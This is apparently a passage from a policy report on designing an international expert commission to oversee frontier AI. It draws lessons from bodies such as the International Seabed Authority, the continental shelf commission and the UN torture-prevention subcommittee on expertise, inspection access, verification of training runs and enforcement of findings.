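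The International Agency for Research on Cancer sometimes invites specialists with conflicts of interest to share their knowledge at its meetings, but does not let them take part in evaluating whether a substance causes cancer. An AI commission could similarly let secondees from AI developers explain a system and answer questions, but not vote or draft findings. It could then bar developers' current employees from membership, and make former employees wait perhaps a year to join, without losing access to developers' expertise.

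### Who reviews the seabed miners

The International Seabed Authority has dealt with this problem for decades. It controls mining on the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction, and its Legal and Technical Commission reviews the plans of companies and state bodies that want to explore there. The commission also checks these contractors' annual reports, assesses environmental effects and drafts rules, according to the Authority's *The Legal and Technical Commission*.

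The International Seabed Authority's 36-state Council elects the members of the Legal and Technical Commission from governments' nominees and must "endeavour" to cover all the relevant fields, from mineral processing and oceanography to environmental protection, economics and law. It has tried to do this mostly by adding seats. Singh (2020) observed in *Latest developments in the election of members of the LTC* that the commission had kept growing without an apparent improvement in its range of expertise. It now has 41 seats. According to the biographies in the Authority's *Meet the members of the Legal and Technical Commission*, about a dozen members are lawyers or diplomats and slightly more are geologists or geophysicists. Only about half a dozen specialise in marine life, although protecting it is one of the commission's main tasks.

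Many members also work for governments with an interest in the outcome. Jamaica's member is her country's deputy permanent representative to the Authority, so she has to represent her government there while serving on the commission as an independent expert. Germany's member heads the marine geology section of BGR, the federal geological institute, and Japan's is a senior manager at the state-owned minerals company JOGMEC. Both organisations hold exploration contracts from the Authority.

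In 2022, a fifth of the commission's 30 members worked for mining contractors, according to Mother Jones' *UN Seabed-Mining Watchdog Doing Business “Behind Closed Doors”* (2022). This does not show that any of them favoured an employer. The law of the sea convention bars members from having a financial interest in seabed mining, but it is unclear whether a salary from a public institute that holds a mining contract counts. An AI treaty would need to specify whether its own ban covers employment as well as shareholdings, particularly if governments start to build frontier models themselves.

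Keeping contractors' employees off the commission would reduce the contractors' influence but not end it. *Navigating private sector contractor participation at the International Seabed Authority*, published by the Norwegian research institute CMI, describes how contractors also take part through their sponsoring states' delegations, working groups between sessions and annual meetings with the Authority. Some of these channels exist because the Authority needs contractors' specialised knowledge. CMI recommends rules on disclosure, conflicts of interest and lobbying. U4's *Managing conflicts of interest at the International Seabed Authority* also examines the risk of corruption and proposes reforms.

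Outsiders find it hard to judge how serious these conflicts are because the commission generally meets in private. Protecting contractors' confidential data is a good reason to close some meetings, but critics quoted in Eco-Business' *Scientists decry lack of transparency at deep-sea mining negotiations* object that the commission closes all of them. Germany and environmental groups also complained about the secrecy in 2022. Ardron (2016) suggested treating information as public unless the Authority decides otherwise, opening set parts of the commission's meetings to observers, and publishing mining contracts and contractors' annual reports.

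An AI commission could adopt most of these ideas. It would have to keep secret the model weights and any test results that would help an attacker, but it could publish which tests it relied on, who ran them and how much computing power they used. A rival government could then judge the quality of a clearance without seeing the model.

The seabed commission's possible bias matters more because its favourable recommendations are hard to overturn. Under the *Agreement relating to the implementation of part XI* (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1994), the Council considers a plan to explore only after the commission has made its recommendation. To reject a plan the commission favours, the Council needs a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in each of four groups of states, called chambers. One chamber consists of four states chosen from the eight that have invested the most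 in seabed mining. If two of those four vote for the plan, the Council has to approve it even if the other 34 members vote to reject it.

An applicant with the commission's support is almost sure of approval, but the Council can still approve a plan that the commission opposes. If an AI treaty gave the same weight to an expert recommendation that a model was safe, developers would have a strong reason to focus on influencing the 18 members. A rule that made only recommendations to delay a release hard to overturn would at least not reward such influence.

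The agreement also let governments replace part of the commission's technical check. Companies that had done substantial work on the seabed before the convention took effect did not have to prove their technical and financial qualifications to the commission. The sponsoring state only had to certify that they had spent at least $30 million on research and exploration, including at least 10% on the area in question. Negotiators of an AI treaty might want a similar shortcut for established developers, but a company's spending on safety research is weak evidence that its latest model is safe.

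### The queue at the continental shelf commission

The Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf has a narrower task, because it only examines evidence on how far a country's rights over the seabed extend. Its main difficulty has been that its members have too little time for the work.

The United Nations' *Submissions to the CLCS* lists 30 submissions to the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf in just over five weeks of April and May 2009, many of them from states with a legal deadline that May. According to the commission's chair in *Statement by Mr. Aldino Campos* (Campos, 2024), it had received 104 submissions and issued 40 sets of recommendations by June 2024, and 54 submissions were still waiting. The wait before a group of members started on a submission had grown to more than 14 years. The commission issued four sets of recommendations in 2025, and at that rate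 it would need more than 13 years to work through the 54.

From 2013, the commission's members spent 21 weeks a year in New York, and each worked on at least three submissions at a time, according to a 2017 United Nations document. Few employers would release a senior scientist for that long. In 2025 the commission cut its meetings to 15 weeks a year and planned to do more work between sessions. By June 2026 it had received 109 submissions and the backlog was still growing, according to *Opening Remarks by Ms. Elinor Hammarskjöld* (2026). Hammarskjöld is the UN's top legal official, and her office, which serves as the commission's secretariat, has had its budget cut.

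The convention, in a copy published by the Timorese research group La'o Hamutuk, requires governments to cover the expenses of the members they nominate, so a member's hotel and insurance depend on how much the home government can or will pay. A voluntary fund helps members from developing countries. The United Nations' *Report by the Co-Coordinators on the work of the Open-ended Working Group* put the full cost of attendance in 2023 at $130,352 per member, or about $2.7 million for all 21. This total is roughly 3% of the British AI institute's annual budget. Dividing it among all the parties would have cost each state between $271 and $551,084. Some governments preferred to charge a fee to the states whose submissions were under review. No proposal had won general agreement by June 2024.

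These conditions may also make it harder to fill seats. One of the three places for Eastern Europe has been empty since 2015. A treaty that combines narrow technical qualifications with regional quotas and leaves members' expenses to their governments risks similar vacancies. An AI commission would also have to compete with salaries at AI companies.

So few specialists are available that some work for both the commission and the governments that make submissions to it. Members may advise a government on its submission, at that government's expense. In March 2025 Mozambique's delegation told the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf that three of the commission's current and former members had helped with the country's submission, according to the commission's *État d’avancement des travaux de la Commission des limites du plateau continental* (2025). Under the convention, a member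 who has advised a government cannot join the smaller group that examines its submission, but can take part when the full commission considers the result.

For AI, the equivalent would be a commissioner who helped a developer write its safety report, took no part in the first review and then joined the final vote. Such advice could improve the reports, particularly those from countries with little expertise. It would be safer for staff to give the advice and then have no further role in the case.

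### How the speeds compare

Cuba sent its evidence to the continental shelf commission in June 2009, more than six years before OpenAI was founded, and received recommendations in February 2025. The submission spent most of that time in the queue. The commission set up a group to examine it in early 2024 and finished within about a year. Some cases have gone faster, including a revised Russian submission on part of the Arctic Ocean that took just under six months in 2023.

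The seabed commission normally meets twice a year. In 2026 its first session ended on 6 March and its second began on 29 June. Only 33 of the 41 members took part in the first session. The International Seabed Authority's *Legal and Technical Commission concludes first part of 31st session* (2026) described this attendance as "increased engagement".

Developers work on a different timescale. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra between those dates, as 9to5Mac, Reuters and AFP reported.

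| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Cuba's submission on its continental shelf, from arrival to recommendations | 15 years and 9 months |
| The same submission, once a group of members had started on it | About a year |
| Russia's revised Arctic submission of 2023 | Just under 6 months |
| Gap between the seabed commission's two sessions in 2026 | 16 weeks |
| Normal deadline for the seabed Council to act on a recommendation | 60 days |
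| Gap between Anthropic's two releases in September 2026 | 3 weeks |

The comparison is a little unfair to the two commissions. A continental shelf changes slowly, so delay rarely makes the evidence worthless, and states gave neither body a reason to hurry. An AI commission could also reuse much of its work if a new model resembled the last one. But even a year would be too long for a finding meant to affect a model while it is still at the frontier.

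The burst of submissions in 2009 is the more useful warning, because AI releases also come in clusters. A commission with enough staff for an average month could fall behind in one like September 2026. Governments could let it review the most dangerous models first. The continental shelf commission mostly takes submissions in the order they arrive, which is fair to states but would make little sense for models with very different risks.

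### Judging evidence that others prepare

A supporter of the reference design could reply that commissioners don't need to test anything themselves, just as judges rule on medical negligence without examining the patient. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a procedure that would suit such commissioners. Before training a frontier model, a developer might have to submit a structured argument that the training run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power plants do. Experts would then look for gaps in the argument.

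The continental shelf commission works similarly. It relies on data from the governments that want a larger shelf, but any country with a survey ship can measure the same seabed. If the data are weak, the commission can ask for more. Portugal made its submission in 2009 and told the commission in 2025 that it would carry out new surveys, which it expected to finish in 2027.

An AI developer often has the only copy of a model, and may have changed it by the time anyone asks for another test. It can also choose which results to hand over. Suppose it runs ten tests on a dangerous model, each with an independent 20% chance of revealing the danger. If the treaty makes the developer submit all ten results, the chance that at least one reveals the danger is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If the commission picks three results at random, the chance is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If the developer picks the three,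 the chance is nearly zero, because it can almost always find three that don't reveal the danger. More expert commissioners would not help in that case, because they would not see the evidence of danger.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's experience with Boeing shows how dangerous this kind of dependence can be. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about flight-control software in the 737 MAX. The officials deciding what training pilots needed were specialists, but they relied on Boeing for a fact they did not check, and they left the software out of a key report. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

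The US Food and Drug Administration also relies on companies to run most drug trials, but it obtains the data on individual patients, and its statisticians repeat important analyses. The agency therefore doesn't have to trust a company's flattering summary, though the company can still hide information. This work requires a large permanent staff, and an AI commission would need one too, even if it never ran its own tests.

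Belfield expects independent bodies such as the safety institutes to take over more of the testing from developers. They would need structured access (using a model through a controlled connection) and perhaps the weights themselves. Independent testing would make the commission less dependent on companies but more dependent on the few governments with capable institutes. If the British institute prepared all the evidence for a finding against a Chinese developer, China might reasonably ask why a British government department had so much influence.

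Evidence from two institutes in rival countries would be much harder to dismiss. If both tested the same model and agreed, part-time commissioners could rely on the result without doing much technical work. If the institutes disagreed, the commissioners would have to find out why. One institute might have given the model ten times as much computing power, or fixed a software fault that the other missed. The commissioners could ask each institute to explain the difference, but they might need somebody to rerun the disputed test.

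A permanent team of about 30 evaluators could do that. At the British institute's ratio of budget to technical staff, it would cost up to £20 million a year, several times what the continental shelf commission would need to cover all its members' expenses. The team could rerun only the tests that the institutes disputed and a few others chosen at random, so that neither a developer nor an institute could predict which results it would check.

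## Access: what a commission could inspect and verify

Evaluators can rerun a disputed test only if somebody gives them the model. A treaty can give an expert body four degrees of access to evidence:

- reading the reports that governments write about themselves;
- requesting particular documents;
- visiting a site if the government consents at the time;
- visiting a site by right, because the government consented in advance when it joined the treaty.

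Under the reference design, the commission can only request documents. It can ask for the logs of a training run but can't visit the data centre to check that they are complete, so a government that removes some of them runs little risk of being caught. Two existing commissions of elected experts can visit sites, the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture by right and the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission mostly by consent.

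### Visiting prisons by right

A state that joins the Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture agrees to let the Subcommittee's members into any place where it holds people against their will. Members can choose which places to visit, interview detainees in private, and see records of how many people the state is holding and where. A government can object to a visit to a particular place only for urgent reasons, such as national defence, and only temporarily. The Subcommittee announces which countries it will visit, but members arrive at police stations and prisons unannounced, as Scoop's *UN Torture Prevention Body Announces 2026 Visit Plan As Liquidity Challenges Persist* explains.

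In 2024 the UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture made eight visits, entered more than 170 places and interviewed more than 3,800 people (*Eighteenth annual report of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture*, 2025). It planned eight visits for 2025 but could afford only four because the UN was short of cash (UN Geneva, *Vice-Chair of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture Presents Annual Report*, 2026). The subcommittee's protocol has 96 parties, UNB reports, so at four visits a year each country could expect one every 24 years.

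The Council of Europe's torture committee, whose members are also elected experts, makes far more visits. It made 22 in 2025, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Council of Europe's Committee for the prevention of torture (CPT)*, and the Council has only 46 member states. The UN protocol partly makes up for the Subcommittee's rare visits by requiring each party to set up its own monitoring body, which can keep visiting when the Subcommittee cannot.

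Some governments have kept the Subcommittee out despite the treaty. Before 2022, it had suspended three visits, to Azerbaijan, Ukraine and Rwanda, according to the University of Technology Sydney's *UN torture prevention team halts an Australian visit. Why?* (2022). Azerbaijan and Ukraine later let the members return, but the Subcommittee ended its Rwanda visit in 2018. In Ukraine, members could not enter places where they suspected the security service was holding people. They suspended that visit on 25 May 2016 and resumed it on 5 September, according to the Atlas of Torture.

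In October 2022 the Subcommittee suspended a visit to Australia because its members had been unable to enter several places and had not received all the documents they wanted, according to Scoop's *UN Torture Prevention Body Suspends Visit To Australia Citing Lack Of Co-operation* (2022). The federal government had accepted the protocol in 2017, but the states of New South Wales and Queensland refused entry to some facilities, as BBC's *Australia UN visit* explains. In February 2023 the Subcommittee ended the visit because Australia could not promise unrestricted access within a reasonable time, according to the ACT Inspector of Correctional Services' *NPM Joint statement* (2024).

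Nicaragua refused a visit altogether. The Subcommittee's chair raised this with the Committee against Torture and called it the first blanket refusal in more than 80 visits over 15 years, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *United Nations (UN) torture prevention body announces upcoming visits in 2023*.

Four suspended visits out of more than 80 is a fairly good record. But governments that agree to surprise prison visits are probably more cooperative than most, and neither the United States nor China has joined the protocol. An AI treaty could also face the same problem as in Australia, where the government that ratified the protocol did not control the buildings. Private companies own most of the data centres that an AI commission would want to enter, so before the first visit, each party would need to pass a law giving inspectors a right of entry.

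The Subcommittee's reports are confidential unless the state concerned asks for publication. By the end of 2025 the Subcommittee had sent governments 95 reports, and 58 were public. States that publish can apply to a special fund for help in carrying out the recommendations. Confidentiality may make a prison service more willing to admit its problems, but it would defeat much of the purpose of an AI commission, because rival governments would learn nothing from a report unless the inspected government released it.

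### Investigating wars by consent

The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission has existed since 1991 but has never carried out a formal enquiry under the procedure governments designed for it. It has investigated two incidents, in 2017 and 2024, under a different power.

A state that joins Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must make a separate declaration to give the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission a right to investigate. According to a statement by the commission, 78 of the 175 parties have done so. If two states at war have both made the declaration, either of them, or a third state that has also made it, can request an enquiry without fresh consent. Otherwise, a party to the conflict must request the enquiry, and any other party that has not accepted the commission must consent. Braverman (2026), in *Fact-Finding in International Law*, reports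 that many commissioners think governments made the conditions this strict so that the commission would never operate.

In October 2015 an American aircraft bombed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The commission offered its services but could not act without consent, according to *The Independent Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission* (2018), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The United States has never ratified the protocol. China has joined it but has not accepted the commission's competence.

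The Lieber Institute's *The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission and Gaza* (2024) gives two further reasons for the commission's inactivity. Its findings stay confidential unless all parties to the conflict request publication, which made the commission unattractive once governments wanted public accountability for war crimes. Also, according to the article, no war ever broke out between two states that had accepted the commission.

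The war in eastern Ukraine casts some doubt on that last explanation. Ukraine accepted the commission in 1990, and Russia withdrew its acceptance only in 2019. Braverman notes that by 2017 states and UN bodies recognised an armed conflict between Ukraine and Russia. Formally, Ukraine could have requested an enquiry without new consent from Russia, though Russia denied taking part in the war. Someone still has to request an investigation even when states have accepted it in advance.

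The commission has worked through its "good offices", or diplomatic help, which the protocol also lets it use to restore respect for the laws of war. It maintains that it does not need every party's consent to do so. In 2017 the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) asked it to investigate an explosion that had killed a paramedic on patrol in eastern Ukraine. Less than five months after the explosion, the investigators reported that nobody had targeted the OSCE's monitors (OSCE, 2017). In April 2024, after an Israeli strike in Gaza killed seven aid workers, the commission offered its help to the governments of countries whose citizens had died, as Braverman recounts. Poland accepted and received a confidential report that October, according to the Polish government's *Report of the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission* (2025).

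Braverman welcomes this workaround but considers it legally risky, partly because the commission's own rules treat good offices as a possible step after an enquiry. The workaround also cannot compel access, since an agreement with Poland gives investigators no right to question Israeli drone operators.

Ratifying an AI treaty should therefore mean consenting to inspections, as ratifying the Subcommittee's treaty does. If governments could join the treaty and decide later whether to accept inspections, those with the most to hide would probably refuse them. But compulsory inspections might keep some of those governments out of the treaty altogether.

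### What there is to check

A commission would learn less from entering a data centre than a prison inspector learns from entering a cell. The inspector can see that a cell is overcrowded, but a data centre looks much the same whether its chips are training a banned model or answering customers' questions. How hard it is to verify compliance depends on what the commission wants to know.

Chips are the easiest thing to check. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Governments could register every chip and let inspectors check a random sample. If a company had secretly removed 10% of its declared chips, checking 50 would give inspectors a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of finding at least one missing. If it had removed 1%,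 they would need to check about 300 for a 95% chance.

A sample cannot reveal chips that nobody declared. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an American case in which a network smuggled at least $160 million in advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, far fewer than a leading developer uses. Several such networks, however, could equip a serious covert project.

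The size of a training run is harder to verify, because it depends on what chips did over weeks. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. One chip does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days. That is about 8% of the data centre's 36.5 million chip-days in a year, so a verifier who could account for 90% of the chips' time could not rule out such a run. The European Union presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a run of 10²⁵ operations would use less than 1% of the year's chip-days.

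To check a test result, a verifier must establish that the company tested the model it is using and did not alter the score. Security, such as protection of the weights against theft, involves employees' daily habits as well as equipment. A model's use inside the company may be the hardest to monitor, because nobody outside sees it. A developer could use a powerful unreleased model for hacking or for its own AI research, and tests of public products would not reveal this. If the weights can leave the data centre, a verifier must also consider copies running elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights in one closely monitored data centre.

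### Which methods are ready

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND that draws on 18 expert interviews, is the most detailed survey of the methods. It divides verification into four questions. Did the declared training and use happen as described? Did they follow the rules? Have known data centres done any undeclared work? Are there hidden data centres?

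A government that wants to cheat will choose the kind of breach the verifier is least likely to catch. If the verifier would catch 90% each of false declarations, broken rules and undeclared work in known data centres, but only 30% of hidden data centres, the government will build a hidden data centre. The system will then catch only about 30% of deliberate breaches, and, as in the earlier example, a clearance would do little to reassure a rival.

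Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle answer all four questions. Three rely on people, through whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with employees. The other three rely on security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as electricity use.

States could set up the checks that rely on people fairly quickly, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are. The technical checks could eventually give stronger assurance, but Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could evade them until engineers make substantial progress, and they do not say how long that would take.

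Scher and Thiergart judged in November 2024 that physical inspections could begin at once if governments allowed them, while secure methods of locating chips remotely were at least two years away. One possible shortcut is to fit a secure processor in a tamper-proof case beside an existing chip. They estimated that developing a version that reports the chip's location would take one to two years, and that making and fitting the devices in large numbers would take about another year. Most of the methods they examined would need years of research.

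In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues are more confident that credible tools exist, but they too concede that some hardware methods are not ready. They took most of their mechanisms from Scher and Thiergart, so their assessment is not independent confirmation, and one of them works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development.

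| Method | Readiness | Who would have to do the work | What a commission would receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and physical counts | Feasible now, with access | Inspectors on regular visits | A list of missing or extra chips |
| Cameras and seals in data centres | Feasible now, with access | Permanent inspectors | A record of any tampering or movement |
| Whistleblower programme | Feasible now | A small permanent office | Statements and documents |
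| Interviews with employees | Feasible now | Commission members or trained staff | Transcripts |
| National intelligence | In use now | Governments | Whatever a government chooses to share |
| Rerunning parts of a declared training run | Needs research and a data centre that both sides trust | Permanent engineers | A match or a mismatch |
| Data taps and power sensors | Need research | Permanent engineers | Gaps between declared and measured use |
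| Security features inside chips | Need research and possibly new chips | Chip makers and permanent engineers | Signed records of what the chips did |
| Confidential tests of a model | In pilots, but probably not secure against a major state | Professional testers | A score or a pass |

Part-time commissioners could judge the evidence from almost every inspection method, but most methods need permanent staff to gather it. The main exception is interviews, which commissioners could conduct themselves. Members of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture already interview detainees and officials privately in prisons and compare their accounts. An AI commission with a right to visit could interview engineers in the same way soon after a treaty took effect. Interviews would work best for detecting a violation that involved hundreds of people, and would work poorly for detecting a small team using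 a model in secret.

### An undeclared training run

Suppose a treaty requires governments to announce every training run above 10²⁶ operations. A company in one state party uses the 100,000-chip data centre from the earlier calculation for such a run and tells nobody outside the company. The run will take 29 days.

On day 5, a rival government's intelligence agency notices that the site's electricity use has risen sharply and stopped varying between day and night. An informant has also mentioned a new model. The case may stall here, because the rival might stay silent to protect its informant or start a secret run of its own. Suppose it decides by day 8 to tell the commission about the electricity but not the informant.

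The secretariat checks the list of announced runs and finds nothing for that site. But steady power use is weak evidence of training, because the company could be processing a large batch of work for a customer. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could identify training if a well-resourced state were trying to disguise it.

On day 10, the member on duty between sessions sends questions to the host government, which passes them to the company. The company may take a week to answer and its government another to approve the answer. On day 24 they reply that the chips were serving customers and that the detailed logs are confidential. Under the reference design, the commission can only ask again or announce that it is not convinced, and the model will be finished in five days.

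With a right to visit, inspectors could have set off on day 10. They could count the chips, copy the job records and interview engineers separately about their work. If the company claimed that it had processed a customer's data, the commission's permanent engineers could rerun a few samples of that work and check whether the results matched. This would require a data centre that both sides trusted, which states would have to build before any suspicion arose.

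The host government could delay the inspectors' visas, claim part of the building was military, or say it had no power to open a private site. Ukraine took 103 days to let the Subcommittee resume its suspended visit, long enough for more than three such training runs in a row. The treaty could require companies to keep sealed records of their chips' work, so inspectors who arrived late could still reconstruct it. The commission could treat missing records as a breach in themselves.

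The inspectors would then report to the commission, which would have to determine whether the company had split the work into two runs, each below the threshold, or had rented the chips from a cloud provider that did not know how the company was using them. It would also have to determine whether the host government had known about the run or merely failed to check. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers and governments to report suspicious activity, so that a failure to report would count as evidence of complicity. If the evidence was still ambiguous, they would let the verifier move from further questions to a more intrusive inspection and then to a demand for a temporary pause.

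A finding would need the votes of ten of the 18 members. Even with quick inspections and a special session, it would probably come after the training run had ended. It could still matter before release, because developers usually spend some time testing and adjusting a model after the main run.

### Secrets and rival nationals

Developers and governments would have good reasons to resist such inspections. A competitor that copied the weights would get a model that was very expensive to train without paying for the training, and training methods are almost as valuable. A government may also be using the same data centre for military or intelligence work. If a spy posing as an inspector stole any of this information, the loss would be permanent.

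The location and number of chips are less sensitive. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Washington and Beijing might therefore let inspectors from each other's country count chips, at least in commercial data centres. Neither seems likely to let them read training code or records of how a company uses its best model. The US government's June order to keep foreign nationals away from two Anthropic models would have applied to most members of an international commission.

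The treaty could let a government refuse a particular inspector, as the torture protocol does with the outside experts who accompany members. But if China could keep Americans off every team that visited a Chinese company, Washington would have less reason to trust the result. The Fact-Finding Commission's rules for a formal enquiry instead allow each side in a dispute to appoint a temporary member to the investigating team. China's appointee could then watch how the team handled evidence from an American data centre, and Washington's could do the same in China. This would make a finding of compliance more convincing, but it would also give each country a chance to spy.

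A chip feature called confidential computing might reduce the need to choose between secrecy and trust. It lets a chip run a test that both sides have approved while hiding the model from the tester and the test questions from the company. Only the result leaves the machine, and a simple pass or fail reveals very little about the model. Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic.

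But they expect that skilled hackers could break current versions, and a rival state would employ some of the best. Each side would also have to trust the chip. A Chinese developer might suspect a hidden weakness in an American design, and an American verifier might suspect the developer of tampering with the chip.

A commission could keep its members away from the most sensitive material. Specialists would examine the records in a secure room at the developer's site, and the 18 members would receive only a summary of the method, the results and any objections from the company. The members could then publish their decision without the evidence. This would protect secrets better than sending files to part-time members in 18 countries, but the members would have to take much of the summary on trust because, even if they questioned the specialists, they would not know which logs the specialists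 had failed to look at.

### Access by promise

Some outsiders may get deeper access without a treaty, because Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit independent evaluators.

On paper, Anthropic's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees goes further than most inspection treaties would. An evaluator who works alongside employees could see how the company uses a model internally, hear about a planned training run before it starts, and notice when a safety test disappears from the schedule. A visiting inspector would have only days to learn all this, from people who might have prepared their answers.

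A company can withdraw access that it grants voluntarily. Russia withdrew its acceptance of the Fact-Finding Commission during a conflict that the commission might have investigated, and a developer could similarly end an evaluator's access after a dispute or an embarrassing result. A legal right of access would be harder to withdraw and would also cover companies that had promised nothing, including Chinese developers if China joined the treaty.

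| | Access that a company promises | Access by right under a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluators | Usually the company | The commission or another treaty body |
| Who is covered | Companies that volunteer | Every developer in a state party |
| What evaluators see | Possibly daily work inside the company | Whatever the treaty lists |
| Who can end the access | The company | The government, by breaking or leaving the treaty |
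| Who receives the findings | Depends on the agreement with the company | The commission |

A treaty could make access as deep as what has been promised and guarantee it by law. Each party would legally require its frontier developers to admit permanent evaluators, chosen by the commission from an approved list. The evaluators would have to report any undeclared run to the commission. Because they would already be on site when a suspicion arose, the host government could not use a visa dispute to keep them out until a 29-day run had ended.

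## Enforcement: what happens after a finding of breach

Evaluators working inside a data centre might report an undeclared training run within days, and the commission might then find the host government in breach. Under the reference design, the commission's powers end when it publishes the finding. Governments would hold most of the power to impose consequences for the breach.

### From private advice to the Security Council

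The possible consequences run from mild to severe, and different bodies control them.

| Consequence | Who can impose it |
|---|---|
| Private advice on how to fix the problem | The commission |
| Published finding | The commission |
| Loss of treaty benefits, such as shared test results or a vote | The conference of the parties, or the commission if the treaty gives it this power |
| Trade measures, such as a halt to chip exports | Each exporting government |
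| Fines on companies | National regulators and, in the EU, the European Commission |
| Referral to the UN Security Council | Whichever body the treaty names, though only the Council can then order sanctions |

Advice suits a government that broke a rule by mistake or lacks the staff to follow it. But even a body that only gives advice can fail to reach a decision. Under the Kyoto Protocol, South Africa complained on behalf of a bloc of developing countries that 15 industrialised countries had reported late. *Compliance mechanisms in Kyoto* (Manguiat, 2020) reports that the compliance committee's advisory branch could not decide whether to take up the matter.

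A treaty can take away benefits only if it provided some. Trade measures can hurt a state more than losing those benefits, but they also cost the exporting country sales, so governments may hesitate to impose them. The Security Council can bind every UN member, and the International Atomic Energy Agency can already refer cases to it. But the United States and China each have a veto there, so a referral would be useful only against a state that neither wanted to protect. Some draft AI treaties go further and provide for sanctions or force.

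### When a breach does not pay

A simple condition describes when a penalty should deter a government that weighs costs and benefits. Let p be the chance that the commission detects a breach and makes a finding, q the chance that a finding brings a penalty, S the size of the penalty, and G the gain from the breach. Breach does not pay when:

p × q × S > G

Suppose the commission catches 80% of breaches, but only one finding in ten leads to a penalty. A breach then has an 8% chance of being penalized, so the penalty must exceed 12.5 times the gain from the breach to deter it. If half of all findings led to a penalty, the penalty would only have to exceed 2.5 times the gain.

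| | One finding in ten is penalised | Half are penalised | Nine in ten are penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission catches 80% of breaches | 12.5 × G | 2.5 × G | 1.4 × G |
| Commission catches 30% of breaches | 33.3 × G | 6.7 × G | 3.7 × G |

Better inspections catch more breaches, but they can't make up for governments that fail to act on the findings. A commission that catches 80% of breaches deters less if governments penalise one finding in ten than a commission that catches 30% if governments penalise half.

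Wrong findings weaken deterrence too, because a state that may be punished anyway has less reason to comply. If f is the chance of a wrong finding against a compliant state, the condition becomes (p − f) × q × S > G. If one finding in ten leads to a penalty and f is 5%, the penalty must exceed 13.3 times the gain instead of 12.5. If a hostile bloc on the commission raised f to 38%, as in the earlier example of seven loyal members, the penalty would have to exceed about 24 times the gain.

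The formula treats the three quantities on its left side as independent, but a severe penalty may be less likely to be imposed. Commissioners may demand more proof if a finding would cut off a country's chips, and that country's trading partners may look for an excuse not to cut them off. Doubling S therefore achieves little if it also halves q.

It also assumes that a government chose to break the treaty. If a company hid a training run from its own government, the government made no such calculation, though the threat of a penalty might have led it to check on the company more carefully.

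Some gains from a breach also cannot be reversed. A state that secretly trains a much better model may use it to design the next one, or to break into a rival's military networks. A later fine would not take away what the state had learned. If the model caused a disaster, no penalty would undo the harm. In such cases the overseer has to stop the breach while it is happening.

### Findings without penalties

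The Human Rights Committee relies almost entirely on published findings. OpenGlobalRights' *Compliance with UN treaty body decisions* reports on a study of more than 1,400 decisions in which eight UN human rights committees found a violation between 1979 and 2019. States complied with between 19% and 39% of these decisions, depending partly on whether the researchers counted partial compliance. Most of the decisions came from the Human Rights Committee.

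*A Room Full of 'Views'* scores each case from what the government and the complainant wrote to the committee afterwards, so the scores depend on which of them kept writing. The compliance rate may also include governments that would have released a prisoner or changed a law anyway.

Since 1990 a member of the Human Rights Committee has had the job of asking governments what they have done about its views. ISHR's *Follow-up and Grading System* explains that some UN committees also grade the replies. The Human Rights Committee's grades run from A, for a satisfactory response, to E, for a government that acts against the recommendation. But the UN Human Rights Committee's *Follow-up progress report on individual communications* (2025) concedes that the secretariat has too few resources to follow up every case systematically and on time.

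A compliance rate of roughly a third is better than nothing for a body that cannot punish anyone. But most of these cases concern one person, and the remedy may be a payment or a new trial. A government that had to give up a leading AI model would lose far more by complying. The developer might still lose some customers because of the published finding.

### The narcotics board's embargo

The International Narcotics Control Board has a much stronger power on paper. Under article 14 of the 1961 drug convention, it can act when it has objective reasons to believe that a country is seriously endangering the convention's aims. It first confidentially asks for an explanation or proposes consultations, and can then call on the government to take particular measures. If the government does not cooperate, the Board can alert the other parties and the UN's Economic and Social Council. It can also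 recommend that the other parties stop importing drugs from the country, exporting drugs to it, or both. Nine of the 13 members must agree, and the parties don't have to follow the recommendation.

The Board does not appear ever to have recommended an embargo under article 14. It went furthest against Afghanistan, then the source of most of the world's illegal opium, invoking the article in 2000 and alerting the other parties in 2001. It has also used the procedure against a few other states without naming them, and says that those governments took the measures it wanted.

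The confidential cases might show that the threat works, but outsiders can't easily be sure because they don't know which countries were involved or what those countries would have done anyway. The Afghan case shows why the Board might hold back. An embargo covers only the legal trade, so it would have kept morphine from Afghan hospitals without stopping smuggling.

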